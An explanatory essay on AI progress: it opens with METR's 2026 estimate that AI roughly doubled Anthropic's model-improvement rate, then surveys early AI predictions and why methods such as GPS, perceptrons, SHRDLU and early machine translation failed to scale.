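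The speed at which models improve is a more direct measure. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

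The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

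Faster progress could have causes other than AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that these could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times what it was. The figures are too uncertain to show whether AI alone has doubled the speed of progress, which is Anthropic's threshold.

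Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic supplied the data, some of it from unreleased models, and removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two other weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

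Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast. The two figures could both be right, given Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI made 55 per cent of the necessary work 12 times faster and did nothing for the rest, the whole would go about twice as fast.

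The acceleration surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence from other companies is mostly their own statements. A personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin described the company in October as "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for self-improvement in November. Neither report measures how much faster research has become.

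Large teams built all these systems, so the evidence has no bearing on Chollet's claim about single brains. He also denied that an AI could develop one greater than itself, and no AI is known to have done so on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, and Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers use their models mainly as assistants. This fits his view of AIs as contributors to a larger human effort.

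Chollet also expected that better artificial brains would not qualitatively change the pace of that effort, but METR's findings are evidence against this. A doubling within about a year, mostly because of AI, is hard to reconcile with roughly linear progress, although he could reply that computers and the internet accelerated research too and that a doubling is only a difference of degree. The doubling is also evidence from one point in a long process, like Chalmers's example of Turing. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Thorstad, however, doubts that such gains can continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

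## What early AI researchers predicted

The difficulty claim assumes that the founders of AI expected quick success. Some did, and said so in print, but later writers have often shortened or garbled their predictions. In 1950, for example, Turing described a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a computer. He expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting this right after five minutes. The computer would then fool people at least 30 per cent of the time, the figure that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh give in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks mistakenly says Turing predicted a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person.

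### One summer at Dartmouth

The phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested funding for ten people to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The proposal started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposal predicted "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer.

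This was vague, since nobody defined a significant advance and progress on one problem would have been enough. The proposal was more specific about computers, saying that existing machines might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. Brooks points out that no computer of the time had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

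John McCarthy described the outcome from memory three decades later in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). The Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he had asked for, and the money came in December, when most people already had plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and most of the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. "There was no real joint work", he wrote, and nobody produced a report. He traced two results to the meeting. Minsky's idea that a program could use a diagram to guide a proof led to Herbert Gelernter's geometry program by 1959, and McCarthy used a technique from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw in his programming language, Lisp.

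In his 1987 account, McCarthy put much of the blame on the timing of the grant. According to a history of AI that Muehlhauser cites, McCarthy said in 2006 that the main reason the workshop fell short of his expectations was "that AI is harder than we thought". The summer did not strictly test the prediction, because the group never worked together as the proposal required. But larger groups went on struggling with the problems on the list for decades, so Armstrong and colleagues have good grounds for calling the Dartmouth forecast wildly inaccurate. They add that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time.

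### The perceptron in the press

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed an early artificial neural network called the perceptron. Its light sensors connect at random to a set of association units, which feed a response unit. An experimenter shows the machine a square and forces it to give the response that stands for squares. The active association units that support this response then gain strength. A new square tends to activate many of the same units, so the machine will probably give the same response.

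The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, and newspapers reported it in July 1958. The New York Times headline of 13 July was "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) cited an Oklahoma paper's headline, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", and complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He insisted that a perceptron was first of all a model of the brain, not a device for artificial intelligence.

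But in his own summer article, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive and identify its surroundings without human training or control. He also imagined automatic translators, automatic pilots and a robot passenger that would describe new environments in space. His evidence was a mathematical theory and some simulations on an IBM 704 computer. For a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, the theory predicted an 85 per cent chance of correctly classifying a square or circle chosen at random.

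The same article warned readers not to expect practical applications "in the immediate future", and left open whether the next stage would take two years or ten. The headlines left out Rosenblatt's cautions, but he had created much of the excitement himself. The publisher's description of Dobson's *Perceptron* says that the machine's backers, the press and its inventor all oversold it. Rosenblatt's article set no date for a machine with human abilities, so it shows enthusiasm, but not a missed deadline.

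### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Herbert Simon did set deadlines. On 14 November 1957 he spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, giving a talk whose content he had worked out with Newell. It appeared the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He made four predictions for the next ten years:

- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
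- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

He added that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he gave no date.

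The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the reasoning that led up to these predictions. Simon was discussing ill-structured problems, where the goal is vague or nobody has a workable method of calculation. He thought that most of an executive's important decisions were problems of this kind and that computers had begun to solve them. He warned that successful examples "are still very few". They included a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that found proofs of theorems, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He said one machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers", but he credited the chess machines only with the rudiments of the game.

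Chess took about forty years instead of the ten Simon predicted. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, on hardware far more powerful than anything Simon had. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes somebody who had read about the chess program behind the prediction and laughed at it, "because I knew too much about chess".

According to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, many AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue eventually succeeded at chess but could do almost nothing else, so its success did not support this belief.

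In his most quoted prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, which discusses who would do which jobs in 1980. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of problem solving, some face-to-face services, and work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI.

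The passage shows that Simon expected people to still hold many jobs in 1980. It qualifies his technical claim much less, because comparative advantage can leave people in jobs that machines could do better. Suppose a machine processes ten invoices in the time a clerk takes to process one, and repairs two pumps in the time a mechanic takes to repair one. If machines are scarce, employers gain more by using them for invoices and leaving the pumps to the mechanic. Simon's claim that machines would be capable of "any work" could therefore be true while people still had jobs. Quoting the sentence to show that he expected machines to replace everybody by 1980 misreads him. His forecast of what machines would be able to do was still bold, and it was wrong.

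### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, quantified his uncertainty and later revised his estimates. Muehlhauser collects the texts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (between 13 and 30 years). This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

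In 1962 he estimated that the whole sequence, including the explosion, would happen by 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion. He reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million in human form, so the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that.

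By 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His estimate in 1962 had been 1978, so the predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Marvin Minsky's predictions were less exact. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In a 1967 book he said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

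| Prediction | Who and when | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers fool an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time in five minutes | Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | Missed |
| A significant advance on at least one major problem in one summer | McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | Summer 1956 | No joint work; ideas that fed into a geometry program and Lisp |
| Computer is world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late |
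| Computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Missed; AI systems were settling open questions by January 2026 |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Hard to judge, since they named no critics and no test |
| Most psychological theories take the form of programs or statements about them | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
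| Machines can do any work that a man can do | Simon, 1960 | 1980 | Missed |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1962 | 1978 | Missed |
| AI "substantially solved" | Minsky, 1967 | About 1992–1997 | Missed |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good, 1970 | 1984–2004 | Missed |

### The quotation in Life magazine

The table omits the most startling prediction attributed to Minsky. In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot built in California. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself. Other researchers supposedly thought this a little optimistic and predicted it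 would take fifteen years.

Minsky vehemently denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, although nobody had demonstrated the robot to him. The team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit.

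These witnesses had reason to be embarrassed by the article, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. But the article also contains errors that can be checked without relying on anyone's memory. It misspells the robot's name as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claims that, with the right equipment, the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, though Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. A reporter this careless is a poor source for an exact quotation, and the request for fifteen years also comes from him. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless cite the article as an example of people claiming that AI would arrive soon.

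Minsky's later account of his views also needs some care. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing this range dates from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy giving a similar one from 1977. Both dates are after the first deadlines had passed. The roboticist Hans Moravec even claimed, in a 1988 book, that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Minsky's 1967 book is better evidence of what he thought than either the magazine or his recollections, because he wrote it himself at the time.

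### How many researchers shared the optimism

In 2016, Muehlhauser examined the common view that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later accounts often exaggerate it. The vast majority of early publications did not mention how soon human-level AI might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about timing. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971.

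Researchers disagreed widely in the first survey of expert opinion. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) No such machine existed in 1992 or 2022, so more than half of the answers were too early. But the largest group chose the latest option, and only about a quarter gave an answer similar to Simon's or Minsky's. Michie apparently did not ask how confident people were, so somebody who answered "20 to 50 years" might have thought a later date almost as likely.

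Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was one of the more cautious researchers. McCarthy recalled that when the two edited a collection of papers in the mid-1950s, Shannon rejected any title that suggested machine intelligence because he did not want to seem arrogant. They called it *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy chose the bolder "artificial intelligence" for the summer project partly in reaction. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines would become smarter than people only "a long way in the future", if ever. He did expect remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs guided by rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks without a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

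John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, was more sceptical than Shannon and was not an expert in computing. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. Minsky also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic nearly three million times faster than a 704.

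Others thought machines might go very far but did not commit to a date. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, thought it entirely possible that machines would "in due course" outdo the brain in most of the functions that people considered their own. In the meantime he wanted people and computers to work in partnership. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Oliver Selfridge, whose letter-recognising program Simon had cited as a sign of progress, was also cautious. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quotes him and Ulric Neisser as saying that people often do not know how they recognise a pattern.

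After about 1973, few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term. The collection of 65 forecasts has only three from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. Funding for AI surged again in the early 1980s, but it went mostly to expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

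This time older researchers warned against inflated expectations. Patrick Winston of MIT said in 1982 that when funding had been scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter" of disappointment. The founders' promises of human-level AI came mainly from a few prominent people in a period of less than twenty years, although supporters of the difficulty claim often cite seventy years of broken promises.

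It is harder to settle whether an outsider could have told at the time that these people were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues think that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but the critics did better. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours of reading and conversation, but that more than 40 hours would probably have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after Dreyfus's critique came out in 1965. He concedes that he cannot know what he would have thought of that critique without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

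## Methods that worked on small problems and failed on large ones

AI's founders were optimistic partly because early programs had worked. By 1960 computers had proved theorems, played checkers and translated Russian sentences into English, and it seemed reasonable to expect bigger computers and longer programs to handle bigger problems. Often they couldn't, because the early problems were too small to reveal what made the bigger ones hard.

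### How possibilities multiply

In many cases the hard part was the **combinatorial explosion**, the exponential growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. Two half-moves (one turn by each player) can therefore go about 35 × 35, or 1,225, ways, and each further half-move multiplies that number by about 35. The table shows how long a computer would take to examine every line of play at a million lines a second.

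| Half-moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 87 years |

The program answers almost at once when it looks four half-moves ahead, so somebody who tries it only at that depth may not guess that looking twice as far takes 1.5 million times as long. Even a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two half-moves further in the same time.

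Programmers therefore look for ways to avoid examining every line. One completely safe shortcut is to skip the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. In the best case, this cuts a search of eight half-moves from 2.25 trillion lines to about 3 million. A riskier shortcut is to consider only moves that look promising. Considering five moves per position leaves 390,625 lines, but the program may discard the winning move. Heuristics are rules of thumb for guiding a search, and much of the argument about early AI was over where good ones would come from.

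### Sixty Russian sentences

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation, in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a system with six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, some of them only word endings. It reportedly translated more than sixty sentences, mostly short statements about organic chemistry.

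The rules relied on numbered tags in the dictionary. For example, the Russian word *o* can mean "about" or "of". Its entry carried tag 141, which made the machine look back for a word with tag 241 or 242. The entry for *nauka* ("science") carried 242, which selected the second meaning, so the machine printed "science of". The linguists could check by hand how the words in their chosen sentences affected one another. But 250 entries can form 62,500 ordered pairs, and 20,000 entries can form 400 million.

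Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He also predicted that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating in important fields of several languages, though he warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. In a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. That was a reasonable claim about storage, since IBM estimated that the computer could hold about a million five-letter words, but storing words was much easier than translating them.

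Ten years later, the US government asked for an independent assessment of the research it was funding. John Pierce, the sceptic who had asked Minsky how long his bets would take, chaired the committee, known as ALPAC. The committee concluded in its report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966, chapter "The Present State of Machine Translation"), that no machine had translated general scientific text without human editing, and that none would do so soon.

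The committee printed samples from four systems that had translated an article on space biology. One system often listed several meanings instead of choosing, as in "earth/land/soil" and "safe/not dangerous/secure". One clause of its output has choices at eight points, allowing 5,832 readings. In a test on physics texts, readers of unedited machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The committee also reprinted some of the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read than the newer samples, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

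Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw. Georgetown had built the 1954 system for a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems, two of them still experimental, had to translate text not prepared for them. He is right that the comparison can't show that translation systems had got worse, but the same difference explains why the 1954 demonstration had misled people.

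Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, thought the work had reached a "semantic barrier" and that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand the text. He remained convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. Hutchins credits the ALPAC report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years, though a few projects continued, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. Hutchins also corrects the committee's widely repeated figure of $20 million for government spending. That total included other work and computer equipment, and American translation research probably received $12–13 million.

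Translation programs eventually succeeded by learning from large collections of human translations, an approach that became common in research from about 1990. By the early 2010s, when Stuart Armstrong published *AI prediction case study 2*, computers could translate most passages at least understandably, more than half a century after Dostert's five years had ended.

### A general problem solver

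Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted a single program that could work on many kinds of problem. Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, of the late 1950s kept its strategy separate from its knowledge of any subject. A user described the starting point, the goal and the available actions. According to a University of Texas course page, GPS then found the difference between the present state and the goal, and picked an action that would reduce that difference.

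The General Problem Solver (GPS) reasoned about proofs in logic, and about puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, in the way a traveller might plan a trip from her house to another city. The difference between where she is and where she wants to be is distance. A train reduces distance, but she has to be at the station to catch one. Getting to the station becomes a new goal, for which she needs a taxi, and she can call one at once.

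In a RAND memorandum, Newell described GPS modestly, as a program for exploring how problem solving works in general and how people do it, but its inventors had larger hopes. McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that they had believed any problem-solving ability would fit their scheme and had published predictions on that basis, but "regrettably they were mistaken".

Choosing actions that reduce a difference narrows the search, but the possibilities still multiply with each step. If three actions look useful at every step, a five-step solution is one of 243 sequences, while a twenty-step solution is one of about 3.5 billion. Some solutions also require a step away from the goal, such as rowing the boat back in the river puzzle. For every new subject, a person had to work out a suitable description and say which actions reduced which differences, and this work could be a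 large part of solving the problem. A textbook passage on the Taylor & Francis website concludes that GPS could never solve real-world problems.

Researchers first got around this obstacle by giving up on generality. The expert systems of the 1980s did useful work because each handled one narrow task. About sixty years after the General Problem Solver, large language models came much closer to what it was meant to be, since they can attempt problems from many fields, stated in ordinary language.

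### What a perceptron cannot compute

Rosenblatt expected machines like his perceptron to progress from identifying squares and circles to identifying their surroundings. The perceptron adjusted only one set of connections, those from its association units to its response unit. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved limits on what any machine of this kind could compute, however long it trained.

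The simplest example of this limit involves two squares, each light or dark. Suppose a response unit connects directly to both and should switch on when exactly one is dark. The first square adds *a* to the unit's total if it is dark, and the second adds *b* if it is dark. The unit switches on when the total exceeds a threshold *t*.

- When both squares are light, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0.
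- When only one is dark, the unit must switch on, so a and b are each greater than t.
- Then a + b is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, and the unit also switches on when both are dark.

No choice of a, b and t avoids this mistake. A perceptron can avoid it with an extra association unit that detects when both squares are dark and has a large negative weight. This works for two squares but is hopeless on a large grid.

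A perceptron can tell whether the number of dark squares on a grid is odd, but if each association unit checks whether every square in some group is dark, the perceptron needs a unit for every possible group. A grid of 3 by 3 squares has 511 groups, while a grid of 20 by 20 has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Better-designed units would reduce the number, but Minsky and Papert proved that at least one of them would have to examine every square on the grid. They also showed that if each unit can examine only a fixed number of squares, no perceptron can tell on grids of every size whether a figure is in one piece.

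According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, research funding for neural networks then "soon dwindled to almost nothing". The proofs, however, did not cover networks that learn in several layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers would not help much, but they presented this as a judgement for others to test. At the time, nobody had a practical way to calculate how much each connection deep inside a network contributed to an error.

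In 1986, seventeen years after the book, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could do this. It starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how to adjust every connection. But neural networks did not clearly beat other methods at recognising objects in ordinary photographs until 2012, after researchers had much larger collections of pictures and faster computers.

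### A conversation about blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis at MIT, held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It carried out instructions to stack the blocks, queried instructions that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what was on the table or had been there earlier.

The program used a record of what was on the table to interpret sentences. "Put the pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that a pyramid now on a block should go in the box, or that the pyramid should go on a block already in the box. If the box is empty, only the first reading makes sense, and a program can work this out from a record of where everything is.

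In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, called the thesis exceptionally good. He reported that it had restored some researchers' faith in AI and made them hope for robots that people could talk to, or even a revival of machine translation. Lighthill did not share these hopes. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop, and he expected any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject to be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

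The number of possible arrangements grows quickly even on Winograd's table of blocks. If all that matters is which block sits on which, three blocks have 13 arrangements and ten have almost 59 million. Words also have more possible meanings beyond the table. In sentences about the blocks, "on" nearly always means resting on top of something. Elsewhere a person can be on a committee or on time, and a house can be on fire, so a program has more readings to consider and needs more facts to choose between them.

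Muehlhauser reports that when Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, the field was growing explosively. By the time Hillis joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the methods behind them didn't seem to work on larger problems.

Programs that could hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject appeared about fifty years after Winograd's thesis. These programs, large language models, learn from huge amounts of text and draw little on his hand-written rules.

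### Lighthill's case against general methods

Lighthill discussed SHRDLU in a wider survey of AI. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, for a personal view of the field to help it judge funding requests, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He approved of work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain. But he thought that research on general-purpose "robots", a term he applied even to programs such as SHRDLU, had failed to connect those two areas.

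Lighthill found that programs across the field succeeded when programmers gave them a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Programs that relied on general methods, such as proving theorems by pure logic, failed because the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled any gain from faster computers. Heuristics helped, but he thought they came from human experience. He argued that in computer chess the intelligence came from the people who wrote the formula for scoring positions, and the machine added only speed and reliability. He concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

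McCarthy replied that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion and had heuristics to reduce it. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. But he thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's main aim, to study how problem solving works, whether in animals, people or machines. He wasn't surprised that programs needed detailed knowledge, since how to represent knowledge in a program was a major problem in AI. He pointed out that chess programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, not because they had misjudged the position at the end of it. Progress therefore depended on choosing which lines to examine as well as on the formula for scoring positions.

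McCarthy also criticised his own field for what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Somebody gets a computer to do something for the first time and publishes the fact without explaining which mechanisms made it work. Readers then have little basis for judging whether the program could handle a larger problem.

He mentioned a £250 bet that depended on chess programs improving by 1978. He lost it when the chess master David Levy beat the leading program that year.

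Lighthill was right that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge. He was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, which he thought was "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He was also wrong that useful heuristics must come from people. In 2017, 44 years after his report, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone which of the around 250 moves in a Go position were worth considering.

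The organisation that republished the papers online blames the report for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Elsewhere the effect was smaller. Muehlhauser cites a history in which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes".

### The first-step fallacy and Dreyfus

In 1951 MIT appointed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to survey the prospects for machine translation. He later coined the term **first-step fallacy** for the mistake of taking success on a simple version of a problem as evidence that the full problem is nearly solved. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the idea central to his criticism of AI. He compared people who make this mistake to someone who climbs a hill and assumes he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

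Some first steps do lead to the goal, however. Dostert called his demonstration a "Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers made their first powered flights in 1903. The longest flight that day lasted less than a minute, but in 1919 two airmen flew non-stop across the Atlantic. The Wrights' short flight required enough lift and power to stay up, and a way to control the aircraft. Translating selected sentences did not require the machine to choose among meanings in unfamiliar text. Dostert's team could have tested that ability by giving the system sentences that nobody had prepared for it. Similarly, anyone who ran a chess program at two, four and six half-moves would have foreseen the combinatorial explosion at greater depths.

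In *Alchemy and AI*, a combative 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong's case study concludes that he was right, often for the right reasons. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and decent chess programs to take a long time. He also saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things.

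His tone probably reduced his influence. Armstrong and colleagues think his work could have improved AI research if it had been less hostile to researchers.

Dreyfus was wrong to infer the limits of computers from the failures of existing methods. His inference was the reverse of the first-step fallacy, because it treated the failure of the first methods as evidence that later ones would fail too. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought that people would eventually have to consider machines that were not digital. He also distrusted heuristics, which later became essential to successful chess programs. Digital computers went on to beat the world chess champion and translate ordinary text, using methods that Dreyfus had not foreseen.

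One reader of the case study compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, because someone who always predicts failure will sometimes be right. Armstrong replied that the 1965 paper gave correct explanations as well as correct predictions, when most experts disagreed. The explanations are a better reason than the predictions to take the paper seriously, because researchers could check them one at a time.

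## Knowledge and skills that people use without noticing

Anyone who ran a chess program at increasing depths could see the combinatorial explosion begin. Other difficulties were harder to foresee, because people tend to judge a task by how much effort it seems to take, and they feel only the conscious part of the work. Multiplying 47 by 86 in your head therefore seems more demanding than picking up a cup. But people find the cup's edges, judge its distance and adjust their grip without noticing, and a researcher who plans a project by how hard the task feels will leave these steps out.

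### Moravec's paradox

**Moravec's paradox** is the observation that what is easy for people, such as seeing and walking, is often hard for machines, and vice versa. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers discovered that finding and handling objects was harder to program than mathematical reasoning. By 1965, their programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. About twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon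 University had two chess computers that played at the level of the world's top 100 players, but a person had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

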